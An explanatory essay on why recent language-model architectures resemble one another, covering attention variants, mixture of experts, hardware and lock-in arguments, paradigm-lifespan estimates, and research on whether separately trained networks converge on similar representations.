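A transformer is a stack of nearly identical blocks. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 61 of them. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

In the attention part, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes in. Several units called heads do this in parallel. In GPT-2 each head has its own keys and values, but storing them takes a lot of memory when the text is long. Most developers now use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, or latent attention, which compresses them before storage. Many also use sliding windows, which limit some layers to recent tokens. With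 a window of 4,096 tokens, such a layer compares the last token of a 256,000-token text with 1.6% of the text.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts attention mechanisms across 138 model descriptions. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives appear in 96, latent attention in 36, and sliding windows or similar patterns in 46. Only four models, including GPT-2, mainly use the older kind of attention. The categories overlap, and developers who release many versions are counted many times.

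The biggest change in the feed-forward part is mixture of experts, which replaces one large network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can then store more knowledge without using all its weights at every step. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each such layer and uses nine at a time. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten releases, which include most of the 2026 models in the table.

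| Model | Released | Weights in total | Weights used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion (6%) | Latent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | About 400 billion | 17 billion (4%) | Grouped-query |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion (3%) | Grouped-query, with sliding windows |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion (3%) | Latent |
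| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion (5%) | Latent and sparse |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion (4%) | Grouped-query in some layers, linear in the others |

The remaining parts differ even less. Normalisation keeps the numbers that pass between layers in a stable range, and nearly all these models do it by dividing each list of numbers by its root mean square. They differ mainly in where they normalise. GPT-2 normalises before each part of a block, OLMo 2 after each part, and Gemma 3 both before and after.

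Attention also needs information about word order. GPT-2 adds a learned list of numbers for each position. Most newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. Trinity Large doesn't use this rotation in the layers that attend to the whole text.

The training stages are much the same as Olmo 3's, with variations such as predicting several tokens ahead or mixing images into the pretraining data. Nanbeige 4.1 3B, a small model from 2026, has the same components as Llama 3.2 3B from 2024. According to Raschka, most of Nanbeige's improvement over its predecessor came from more post-training.

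Several of these choices seem to make little difference to quality. Trinity Large and the similarly sized GLM-4.5 differ in several components, but their base models perform almost identically. MiniMax M2.5 uses grouped-query attention with no extra efficiency measures, yet it was more popular than GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. These comparisons are rough because the models' data and training also differ. They don't suggest that the field has found one best set of components.

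Much of the resemblance comes from copying. Kimi K2 is a larger version of the DeepSeek V3 design, which Mistral Large 3 also adopted. DeepSeek later introduced its own version of sparse attention, in which a small extra component selects which earlier tokens get a full comparison. Of the 14 models in the gallery that use it, 13 come from other developers. By Galton's reasoning, these 14 models are closer to one independent discovery than to 14 because they share a source.

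### Departures from the plan

The most common departure is a hybrid, such as Solar Open 2, that keeps some attention layers and replaces the others with recurrent or linear-attention layers. The replacements include state-space layers such as Mamba. These layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so the computation needed to read a text grows in proportion to its length, whereas with full attention it grows with the square of the length. But they can't retrieve details as precisely, which is why Alibaba's Qwen3-Next keeps full attention in every fourth layer.

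Hybrids have moved from side projects to main products. Alibaba's Qwen team first offered one as an alternative to its standard models, then used the same mechanism in Qwen3.5. The gallery lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among its linear-attention hybrids, but not Kimi K2.5, K2.6 or K2.7 Code. Hybrids are attractive because they are fast: when the text is 32,000 tokens long, the hybrid Ling 2.5 produces it 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, a model of the same size. Raschka lists 23 models with linear attention or similar layers and nine with Mamba or related layers. Only one of the 138 models, xLSTM 7B, has no attention at all.

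Diffusion language models depart from the plan in another way. During training, the network learns to fill in tokens that the developers have hidden at random. To write, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them over several rounds, in no fixed order. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that Chinese researchers released in 2025, performed about as well as Llama 3 8B. The network that fills the blanks is still a transformer, so LLaDA's architecture is close to Llama's even though its training objective is very different.

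The overall plan has therefore lasted since 2019 while attention, its most distinctive part, has become more varied.

### The bitter lesson

Current AI designs may resemble one another because designs that make good use of computation outperform the others. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds progress back, and that a more general method overtakes these systems as computation gets cheaper. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of almost unlimited computation.

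His examples come from four fields. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

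This explains why most current systems are large learned networks and not collections of handwritten rules, but not why so many are transformers, since recurrent networks also learn from data and can be made larger. Transformers had an advantage because they process all the tokens of a training text at once, and so can use thousands of a chip's parallel circuits, while a standard recurrent network has to go through the text in order. How much computation a method can use therefore depends partly on the chips it runs on.

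Sutton's argument may not favour language models in the long run. In the same essay, he asks for agents that can make discoveries for themselves, which is also the aim of his later work with Silver on learning from experience. The lesson's critics also fairly object that we can learn little from a few famous successes about how often general methods failed.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) writes that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades.

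Neural networks became practical only when suitable hardware was available. In 2012, a team at Google used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Someone with only ordinary processors would have had good reason to think the method impractical.

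Graphics processors and their successors are very good at matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a transformer's running time. A post on the site of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, describes an idea that needs a different operation as a high-risk long shot at best. Hooker argues that as chips become more specialised, unconventional ideas become more expensive to pursue.

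Software has the same effect. Mistral's earlier models used sliding-window attention, but Mistral Small 3.1 apparently doesn't. Raschka suggests that one reason could be speed, because plain attention can run on more heavily optimised code. If so, Mistral gave up a design that saves memory partly because existing software runs a simpler one faster.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could lock the field into that design, to the detriment of rivals such as text diffusion. Text diffusion is a doubtful example, because a diffusion model such as LLaDA runs a transformer at every round, so the same chips suit it fairly well. Its greater disadvantage is in software, because the usual method of storing the keys and values of earlier tokens assumes that those tokens no longer change. A design that needs brain-like chips is a clearer example, because it can't simply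 use a data centre full of graphics processors.

Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a market to build for. Alternatively, researchers can adapt an algorithm to existing chips. In 2024, Tri Dao and Albert Gu redesigned Mamba to mostly use matrix multiplications, and its core layer ran two to eight times faster. Several of Nvidia's Nemotron models later used Mamba layers. A rival design can therefore get around the hardware lottery, but Mamba did so by relying more on the kind of computation that existing chips already did well.

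### Arthur's model of lock-in

An early advantage of this kind can last even after its cause has gone. The economist Brian Arthur showed how in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. In his model, people choose between two technologies, A and B, one person after another. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The value of a technology to each person is

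value = natural fit + r × number of earlier adopters

where r measures how much each adoption improves the technology for those who come later. If r is above zero, there are increasing returns. Adoption might lead to better tools, more trained users or fewer faults.

Suppose that everyone's preferred technology has a natural fit of 10, the other has a fit of 6, and r is 1. At first, everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at each step with equal probability. Once A is five ahead, someone who prefers B gets more from A, because 6 plus A's adopters is now more than 10 plus B's. From then on, everyone chooses A. One technology or the other reaches a five-adopter lead after 25 adopters on average, and each wins half the time. If r were zero, nobody would switch and the two would keep roughly equal shares.

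The technology that wins may not be the better one in the long run. Suppose A stops improving after 100 adopters, while B would have kept improving well beyond that. Nobody knows this at the start, and A happens to win when it has 15 adopters and B has 10. When A reaches its limit, people who prefer B get a payoff of 106 from A and would get only 20 from B. B would need 87 more adopters before they would choose it. Everyone might eventually gain from switching to B together, but the first to switch would be worse off at the time.

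AI research has increasing returns of this kind. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how, once a type of model gains recognition, researchers study it more, adapt it to more settings and find better configurations, which improves its results. When a new design scores lower than the transformer on a benchmark, the gap therefore reflects the years researchers have spent tuning transformers as well as the difference in architecture.

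But the field differs from Arthur's model in two ways that weaken the lock-in. Adopters in his model are small and take the technology as it is, whereas a few AI companies are rich enough to pay for the 87 missing adoptions themselves. Developers can also replace one part of a transformer at a time. Linear attention was adopted this way, which suggests that a rival layer is much easier to introduce than a rival architecture. Arthur's model shows that a worse design can win, but only a fair comparison can show whether the transformer is a worse design.

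### A comparison at equal computation

Convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, dominated image recognition after 2012. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and treat them as tokens, began to replace convolutional networks around 2020. Many researchers came to think that convolutional networks couldn't match transformers when there was plenty of data and computation.

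In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether vision transformers get more accuracy than convolutional networks from the same amount of computation, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. After further training on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, their best network classified 90.4% of the test images correctly, about the same as vision transformers with similar computing budgets. They took the transformers' scores from earlier publications, and a benchmark on which good models all score about 90% can hide differences that matter elsewhere. Still, the result undermines the idea that transformers took over because of such an advantage.

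The field has not gone back to convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues themselves point out that a transformer can use similar components for several kinds of data, and developers now want one model to handle text and images. The largest of the DINOv3 vision models that Meta released in 2025 was a transformer with 7 billion weights. Meta distilled it into smaller models, some of them convolutional, for uses where computing power is scarce, so the older design survives in a niche. Compatibility with the rest of the field benefits users, and in Arthur's model this kind of benefit keeps a winning technology in place.

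### How long will the paradigm last?

A crude way to estimate how long something will last is to look at how long it has lasted already. The blogger Scott Alexander applies this rule, known as Lindy's law, to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay. He is answering people who say that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. His figures follow from the formula

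P(at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

where a is the paradigm's present age. The formula comes from assuming that we are looking at the paradigm at a random point in its life. If it is nine years old, it will last at least three more years only if those nine years make up no more than three quarters of its total life, and the probability of that is 9/12, or 75%.

Alexander dates language models from the transformer's introduction in 2017, which makes the paradigm nine years old. The formula gives even odds that an equally important advance will come within nine years and a 25% chance that it will come within three. For deep learning, which he dates from 2010, the corresponding figures are 16 years and a little over five. He argues that even people who expect another breakthrough as big as deep learning should give it a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s. The formula also gives a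 25% chance that more than 27 years will pass before an advance as important as language models.

The weakest part of the calculation is the starting date. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, and using their full age of about 70 years puts the 25% point 23 years away. Counting from 2024, when models began to write out long reasoning, puts it eight months away. In 2017, for example, dating recurrent networks from the 1997 invention of long short-term memory, the version that language researchers mostly used, would have given them even odds of lasting another 20 years. Dating them from 2014, when they began to take over machine translation, would have reduced that to three years, and they lost their lead in about two.

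We also aren't asking at a random moment. People ask how long language models will last because the models are successful now, and they would have asked less often in 2018 or after a collapse. It is hard to say how much this affects the estimate, or even in which direction.

The next discovery should take longer if the easy ones come first, but the number of researchers has also grown very fast, and Alexander expects AI systems to add to it. He therefore regards the formula's dates as an upper bound on the wait. A new paradigm might also need years to become useful, as the transformer did between 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022, but Alexander argues that most of those years went into building larger models, and that a laboratory could now apply huge amounts of computation to a new method immediately.

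That second answer works only if the new method runs well on existing chips. Otherwise its developers would have to wait for new hardware or spend time reworking the method, as Dao and Gu did with Mamba. Alexander also expects that if language models stop improving, laboratories will try the proposals they already have and find a successor within months. *The Benchmark Lottery* gives a reason to doubt this, because an idea that few people have tuned may fail its first large trial even if it would have succeeded after years of work.

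His argument gives good reason not to assume that a new paradigm would take decades, but it is less convincing about design. An advance as important as the transformer could build on the transformer instead of replacing it, just as the transformer built on deep learning, so the 25% is not the probability that today's designs will disappear.

### Expert opinion

Many academic researchers doubt that the current approach is enough to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. More than 60% thought that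 a system with humanlike reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic.

Two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body. AAAI (2025) warns that this group selected itself. The question about scaling is also ambiguous, because someone who expected little from longer pretraining might have expected a lot from reinforcement learning. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, so its survey can't reflect results from later models.

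More recent doubts come from people who helped build the present systems. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, said that years of scaling had led companies to do much the same thing, and that progress would again depend on new ideas. LeCun, Silver and Tworek have founded companies on similar views. They know the technology well, but they also need investors to believe that a different approach will win. Laboratories that expect language models to improve much further have the opposite interest.

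Even sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus would keep neural networks. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a group of American computer scientists describes six candidates for the next paradigm:

- neural networks combined with symbolic reasoning
- chips that imitate nerve cells
- AI with a physical body
- groups of specialised agents
- AI designed from the start to work with people
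- quantum AI

The designs on the list are possible, but not necessarily likely. Several could be built around a transformer, and developers already build groups of agents from language models. Nerve-like chips would be a bigger departure from current designs. They use little power, but their results can vary between runs, and the field lacks standard methods and benchmarks. Jensen and colleagues also explain why a dominant paradigm tends to look final, as symbolic AI and expert systems did in their day. Its supporters stress what it can do, most researchers are busy using it, and its successor often becomes obvious only in retrospect.

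### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do some of the work of designing AI, which could make designs either more varied or more alike. An agent that writes and tests code with little human effort could revive ideas that people dropped because they were too much trouble. It could write fast software for an unusual architecture, or spend weeks tuning a design that no human team has time for. Both would reduce the advantage that the transformer gets from its popularity. But the same agent was trained on a research literature full of transformers, and people usually ask it to improve a score on existing chips, so it could also produce more designs like the transformer.

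An experiment that Karpathy ran in March 2026 shows what tends to happen under such instructions. He let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for about two days. The agent repeatedly made a change, trained the model briefly, and kept the change if the prediction error fell. About 20 of roughly 700 changes helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent found that a scaling factor was missing from the normalisation of queries and keys, and it found better settings for the optimiser and the starting weights. An experienced researcher had missed these improvements, all of which were made to a transformer.

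Systems built to find new architectures have explored more widely, though within limits set by people. In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues had language-model agents propose, program and test designs for linear attention. After 1,773 experiments, the team reported 106 designs that outperformed their human-designed starting points. The models were small, so some of the gains may disappear at full scale. The researchers also confined the search to linear attention, which developers were already exploring by hand.

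Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from the same year, shows how automated research could strengthen the hardware lottery. It made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also simplified a matrix-multiplication circuit for a future Google chip. Each gain makes the current design slightly cheaper and harder for a rival design to beat. Developers could use the same tool to speed up a rival design, but a 1% saving is worth far more on a system that is already very expensive to train.

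The evidence so far therefore points towards refinement, mostly because of the tasks people have given these systems. Short tests add to this bias, because an agent that judges every idea after a few minutes of training will discard a design that starts slowly and overtakes the transformer only after weeks. B loses to A in the same way in Arthur's model. Finding such a design would require longer training runs for designs that are still behind, and an agent that makes ideas easier to produce doesn't reduce the compute those runs need.

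## Do separately trained networks represent the world alike?

Most leading AI models share an architecture, but they could still represent the world differently. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that their representations are becoming more alike. They hypothesize that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever the networks' architecture, training objective or kind of data.

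The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a caption describing it are like two shadows of one scene. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text will both come to represent the scene itself, so their representations will become similar.

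### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues work out what the shared representation could be in an idealised world made of separate events. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

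where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. If each of them turns up 1% of the time and they turn up together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. If they are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Now suppose that every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one caption. The photographs then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same similarities.

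Colours come close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images and compared the result with the arrangement that language models learn from text. Both roughly match how people perceive colours, with similar shades close together.

Different kinds of data usually don't carry the same information. For example, no caption fully conveys what a total solar eclipse looks like, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that networks with different information can't reach the same representation, and suggest that the networks' representations agree only as far as their information overlaps.

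"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence in real networks. First, each task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so training for many tasks leaves fewer that work. A network that only separates cats from cars could rely on fur, wheels or the background, but one that also has to judge distances and read number plates must represent more of the image. Second, larger networks can express more functions, so if there is one best representation, they are more likely to get close to it. Third, the bias towards simple functions would keep a large network from learning a needlessly complicated representation.

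None of these reasons is conclusive. Training on many tasks may leave only a few possible representations, but those few may still differ from one another. The argument from size assumes that one best representation exists. Which functions count as simple depends partly on the architecture. Networks may also become alike for reasons that have little to do with reality. Huh and colleagues mention that developers often want humanlike systems and choose designs that suit the available chips. Vision and language networks also learn from overlapping parts of the internet.

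### Counting shared neighbours

The list of numbers with which a network encodes an item is often called an embedding. Two networks' embeddings may differ in length and order, but researchers can check whether both networks place the same items close together. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement takes each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks and averages the share that the two have in common:

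agreement = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours) / k

Suppose the items are an apple, a cherry, a lemon, a car and a bus, and k is 2. A vision network and a language network both place each fruit nearest to the other two fruits, so the three fruits score 1 each. Both networks also place the car and the bus next to each other. Each vehicle's second neighbour is the apple in the vision network, because the vehicles in the photographs are red, but the lemon in the language network, because people call a bad car a lemon. The two vehicles therefore score ½ each, and the agreement is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.8.

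Some of that is due to chance. Each of n items has n − 1 possible neighbours, so two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average. In the example, that is 2/4, or 0.5. With Huh and colleagues' values of k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

Huh and colleagues tested language and vision networks on 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions, and found that better language models agreed more with vision networks. The highest score was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level, but the two networks still shared fewer than two of every ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

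Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. CLIP, a vision network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, had representations closer to those of language models than other vision networks did. The similarity fell after further training to sort images into fixed categories. This drop fits the idea that narrow tasks leave more room for different representations, although the lack of captions in that training could also explain it.

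Researchers can also test whether two networks have compatible representations by joining them. They run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the result with a small trained layer, and pass it to the later layers of the other. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear layer was enough for a language model to describe images that a vision network had encoded. Because the trained layer does part of the matching, this doesn't show that the two representations are the same, only that they are compatible.

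### Correcting for size

The trend could be partly an illusion, because larger networks can score higher by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

One factor is width, the length of the lists of numbers, which mainly affects global measures. These compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), makes a table of similarities for each network and scores how closely the two tables match, from 0 to 1. When the lists are long and the items few, even random tables match to some extent. The chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items, but the chance level of neighbour agreement doesn't depend on width.

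The other is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. This requires 144 comparisons for two networks with 12 layers each, and 2,304 for two with 48. With more comparisons, the best match tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that a picture of a cat might go with a description of a bridge. They repeat the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the choice of the best layers, and find the score c that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is then

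(s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the score for the correct pairs, and it is zero if s is below c. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks from the original study's families. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

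### Larger collections and finer distinctions

The size of a collection also affects which items count as neighbours. Among 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a sports car may just be another vehicle, and both networks may match the photograph to it because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore used much larger collections. With millions of items, a vision network might match the car with one photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match its caption with the caption for another car of the same make.

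With k = 10, agreement between Meta's vision network DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means the networks shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Two language models, or two vision networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so enlarging the collection doesn't cause such a steep fall in every pair of networks.

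Agreement between vision and language networks stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection to remain at 1% of its items. The original test used about the same proportion, ten neighbours out of 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues infer that the neighbourhoods in which Gröger and colleagues found agreement were broad categories, so the networks agreed that a car belongs with other cars but not on which cars are most alike.

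Missing detail in captions explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for a standard set of photographs with the help of a language model. Agreement rose at first but levelled off when captions reached 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two networks of the same kind.

They also checked whether agreement had kept rising as language models improved. In a test of 55 models on the original 1,024 items, recent models that scored higher on science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic no longer agreed more with DINOv2. A straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. All the vision networks were DINOv2 networks, so the trend might have gone further with better ones.

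### Which items are related, and how closely

Neighbour agreement differs from CKA in two ways. It is local rather than global, and it ignores exact distances, whereas CKA depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences.

One global measure that ignores distances is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. An engineer might connect towns this way to use as little cable as possible. A tree connecting n items always has n − 1 links, and the measure is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. After calibration, this share generally rose with the networks' size, as neighbour agreement did.

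You and colleagues then added distances. They gave every link that the two networks share a weight of

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ sets how much mismatch the test tolerates. The table shows how much agreement remained as the test became stricter, as a share of the agreement without distances. The second column gives the weight of a link whose length differs by 10%.

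| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test is bound to give lower scores, so the drop alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that the increase in scores with network size also faded at both scales as the test became stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

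### An attempt at a general theory

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tries to explain why these studies disagree. It ranks tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For example, comparing distances is a stronger test than comparing neighbours, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The original hypothesis is that networks agree on the strongest test in this ranking, but its main evidence comes from a weak one.

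Shi and colleagues also question all three later results. They found that taking the best pair of layers and then calibrating can hide a real trend, because the calibration threshold depends on whichever layers have the highest chance level. In one family of language models, this procedure changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of the networks, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. The evidence for it is thin, since two of those families had only three sizes each.

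They attribute the fall in neighbour agreement on large collections at least partly to a change of scale, because with more items the ten nearest neighbours are closer and the comparison is finer. This does not restore the stronger claim, since vision and language networks still agree less on fine distinctions. In their own tests, agreement between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, but agreement between copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights hardly changed.

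The trees from You and colleagues may also add less evidence than they seem to. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the networks' trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more in larger networks.

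Before comparing networks, Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in the embeddings. When Shi and colleagues left this step out for one family of language models, at a fixed layer, the correlation between neighbour agreement and model size changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Even the trend that survived the other criticisms can therefore depend on how researchers prepare the data.

Their theory also predicts which tests separately trained networks will pass. These predictions mostly held in simple mathematical models, but several failed in ordinary networks. One prediction is that, under certain conditions, networks trained with two different objectives should agree on the order of all distances. In image networks that didn't meet those conditions, all 64 pairs failed the test even for neighbours.

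### A model of reality?

Agreement between networks doesn't show that they represent reality accurately, because they could share the same distortions. Philosophers add that similarity can't establish what a representation is about. Suppose a network produces the same pattern of activity for a picture of a fox and a picture of a reddish dog at dusk. The pattern might represent "fox" and be wrong about the dog, or it might represent "fox or reddish dog at dusk" and be right about both. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that measures based on correlation can't solve it, since two networks could have exactly the same pattern on either reading.

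*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data are alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability of events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge towards it. Huh and colleagues could answer that they mean a representation of those probabilities, which their mathematical example describes. But that example relies on a one-to-one pairing that real images and captions lack.

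### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange items alike, it should be possible to translate between their embeddings without knowing which items correspond. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues proposed this strong form of the hypothesis and translated text embeddings between different models. Their method relies partly on cycle consistency, meaning that an embedding translated into the other space and back should end up where it started. They warned that someone who obtained a database of embeddings could translate them to recover information about the original documents.

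This kind of translation is much like matching two maps of the same country that have no place names. A later, simpler method clusters each network's embeddings and matches the two sets of clusters by the pattern of distances within each set. It then looks for a rotation that aligns one network's embeddings with the other's, and refines that rotation step by step.

A successful match shows that the two arrangements have enough in common to reveal it, but they needn't be identical. The evidence is also stronger for text alone than for translation between images and text. Koepke and colleagues note that matching images and text without paired examples has worked in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories, but not on realistic data.

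### Comparisons with brains

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied the simpler method to brain scans of eight volunteers, each of whom had looked at up to 10,000 photographs. They built a separate embedding space for each person using photographs that only that person had seen, then searched for rotations between the spaces.

They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all the volunteers had seen. When they translated from one person's space into another's, the right photograph had an average rank of 2.7, compared with 258 by chance, and came first 78% of the time. The two people's tables of similarities had a correlation of only 0.63, which confirms that translation can succeed when the arrangements match only roughly. The volunteers inherited the same kind of visual system as members of one species, so their similarity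 is not evidence that minds with separate origins converge.

Comparisons between brains and networks are more relevant. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also fitted each person's brain responses to the embeddings of existing networks, which served as a common space. The right photograph's average rank was between 5.5 and 7 with three vision networks, and about 8 with a language model. Brain responses and network embeddings therefore share a good deal of information about what a picture shows. But Gröger and colleagues warn that such comparisons can make a network look more brain-like than it is when they fit a large number of measurements.

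*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a further prediction. If certain factors push networks towards an accurate representation of reality, and brains have such a representation too, those factors should also make networks more like brains. But if language models do become more like brains, a simpler explanation is that they learn from text that people wrote. A network trained on measurements that no human had selected or described would be a better test of the prediction.

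### Equal outputs and different internals

Networks with the same outputs can have different representations. Suppose a network's last step multiplies an internal value by a weight. An internal value of 2 and a weight of 3 give an output of 6, and so do an internal value of 6 and a weight of 1. The task fixes the output but not the scale of the representation. With many internal values, networks can stretch their representations in different directions and still give identical outputs.

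Shi and colleagues tested this with simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of networks at each sample size passed their tests of agreement on neighbours or distances. With weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights, agreement became reliable with at least 4,096 examples. The training method can therefore matter more for convergence than the amount of data.

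The two skull networks differ more deeply. Kumar and colleagues describe the one trained by gradient descent as having a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles the face's symmetry in disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent are mixed together, so changing one disturbs the others. They hypothesize that gradient descent tends to produce such representations even when the output is perfect.

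This conflicts with the simplicity argument for convergence, which predicts that larger networks will find simple, unified solutions. The measures used in studies of convergence can't distinguish between the two views, because they record where a network places items, not how it computes those positions. Two networks could give every item the same neighbours even if one used a single mechanism for symmetry and the other used a dozen. Testing which view is right would require changing parts of large networks and seeing whether related behaviours change together, as Kumar and colleagues did with their small ones.

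### What has converged, and why goals are different

The best-supported conclusion is that capable networks agree on broad categories, even when one learned from images and the other from text. Networks trained on the same kind of data also agree on much finer distinctions. Among older models, agreement between vision and language rose with ability, but that trend depends on how researchers measure agreement and may have levelled off. There is little evidence that networks are converging on the same distances between representations. None of these measures tests whether networks compute their representations in the same way. Researchers also don't know how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from overlapping data, because nobody has compared many capable networks trained on separate data.

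Even complete convergence on one picture of the world would leave goals open. A system that chooses actions by their expected results rates each one by

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × V(outcome), summed over outcomes

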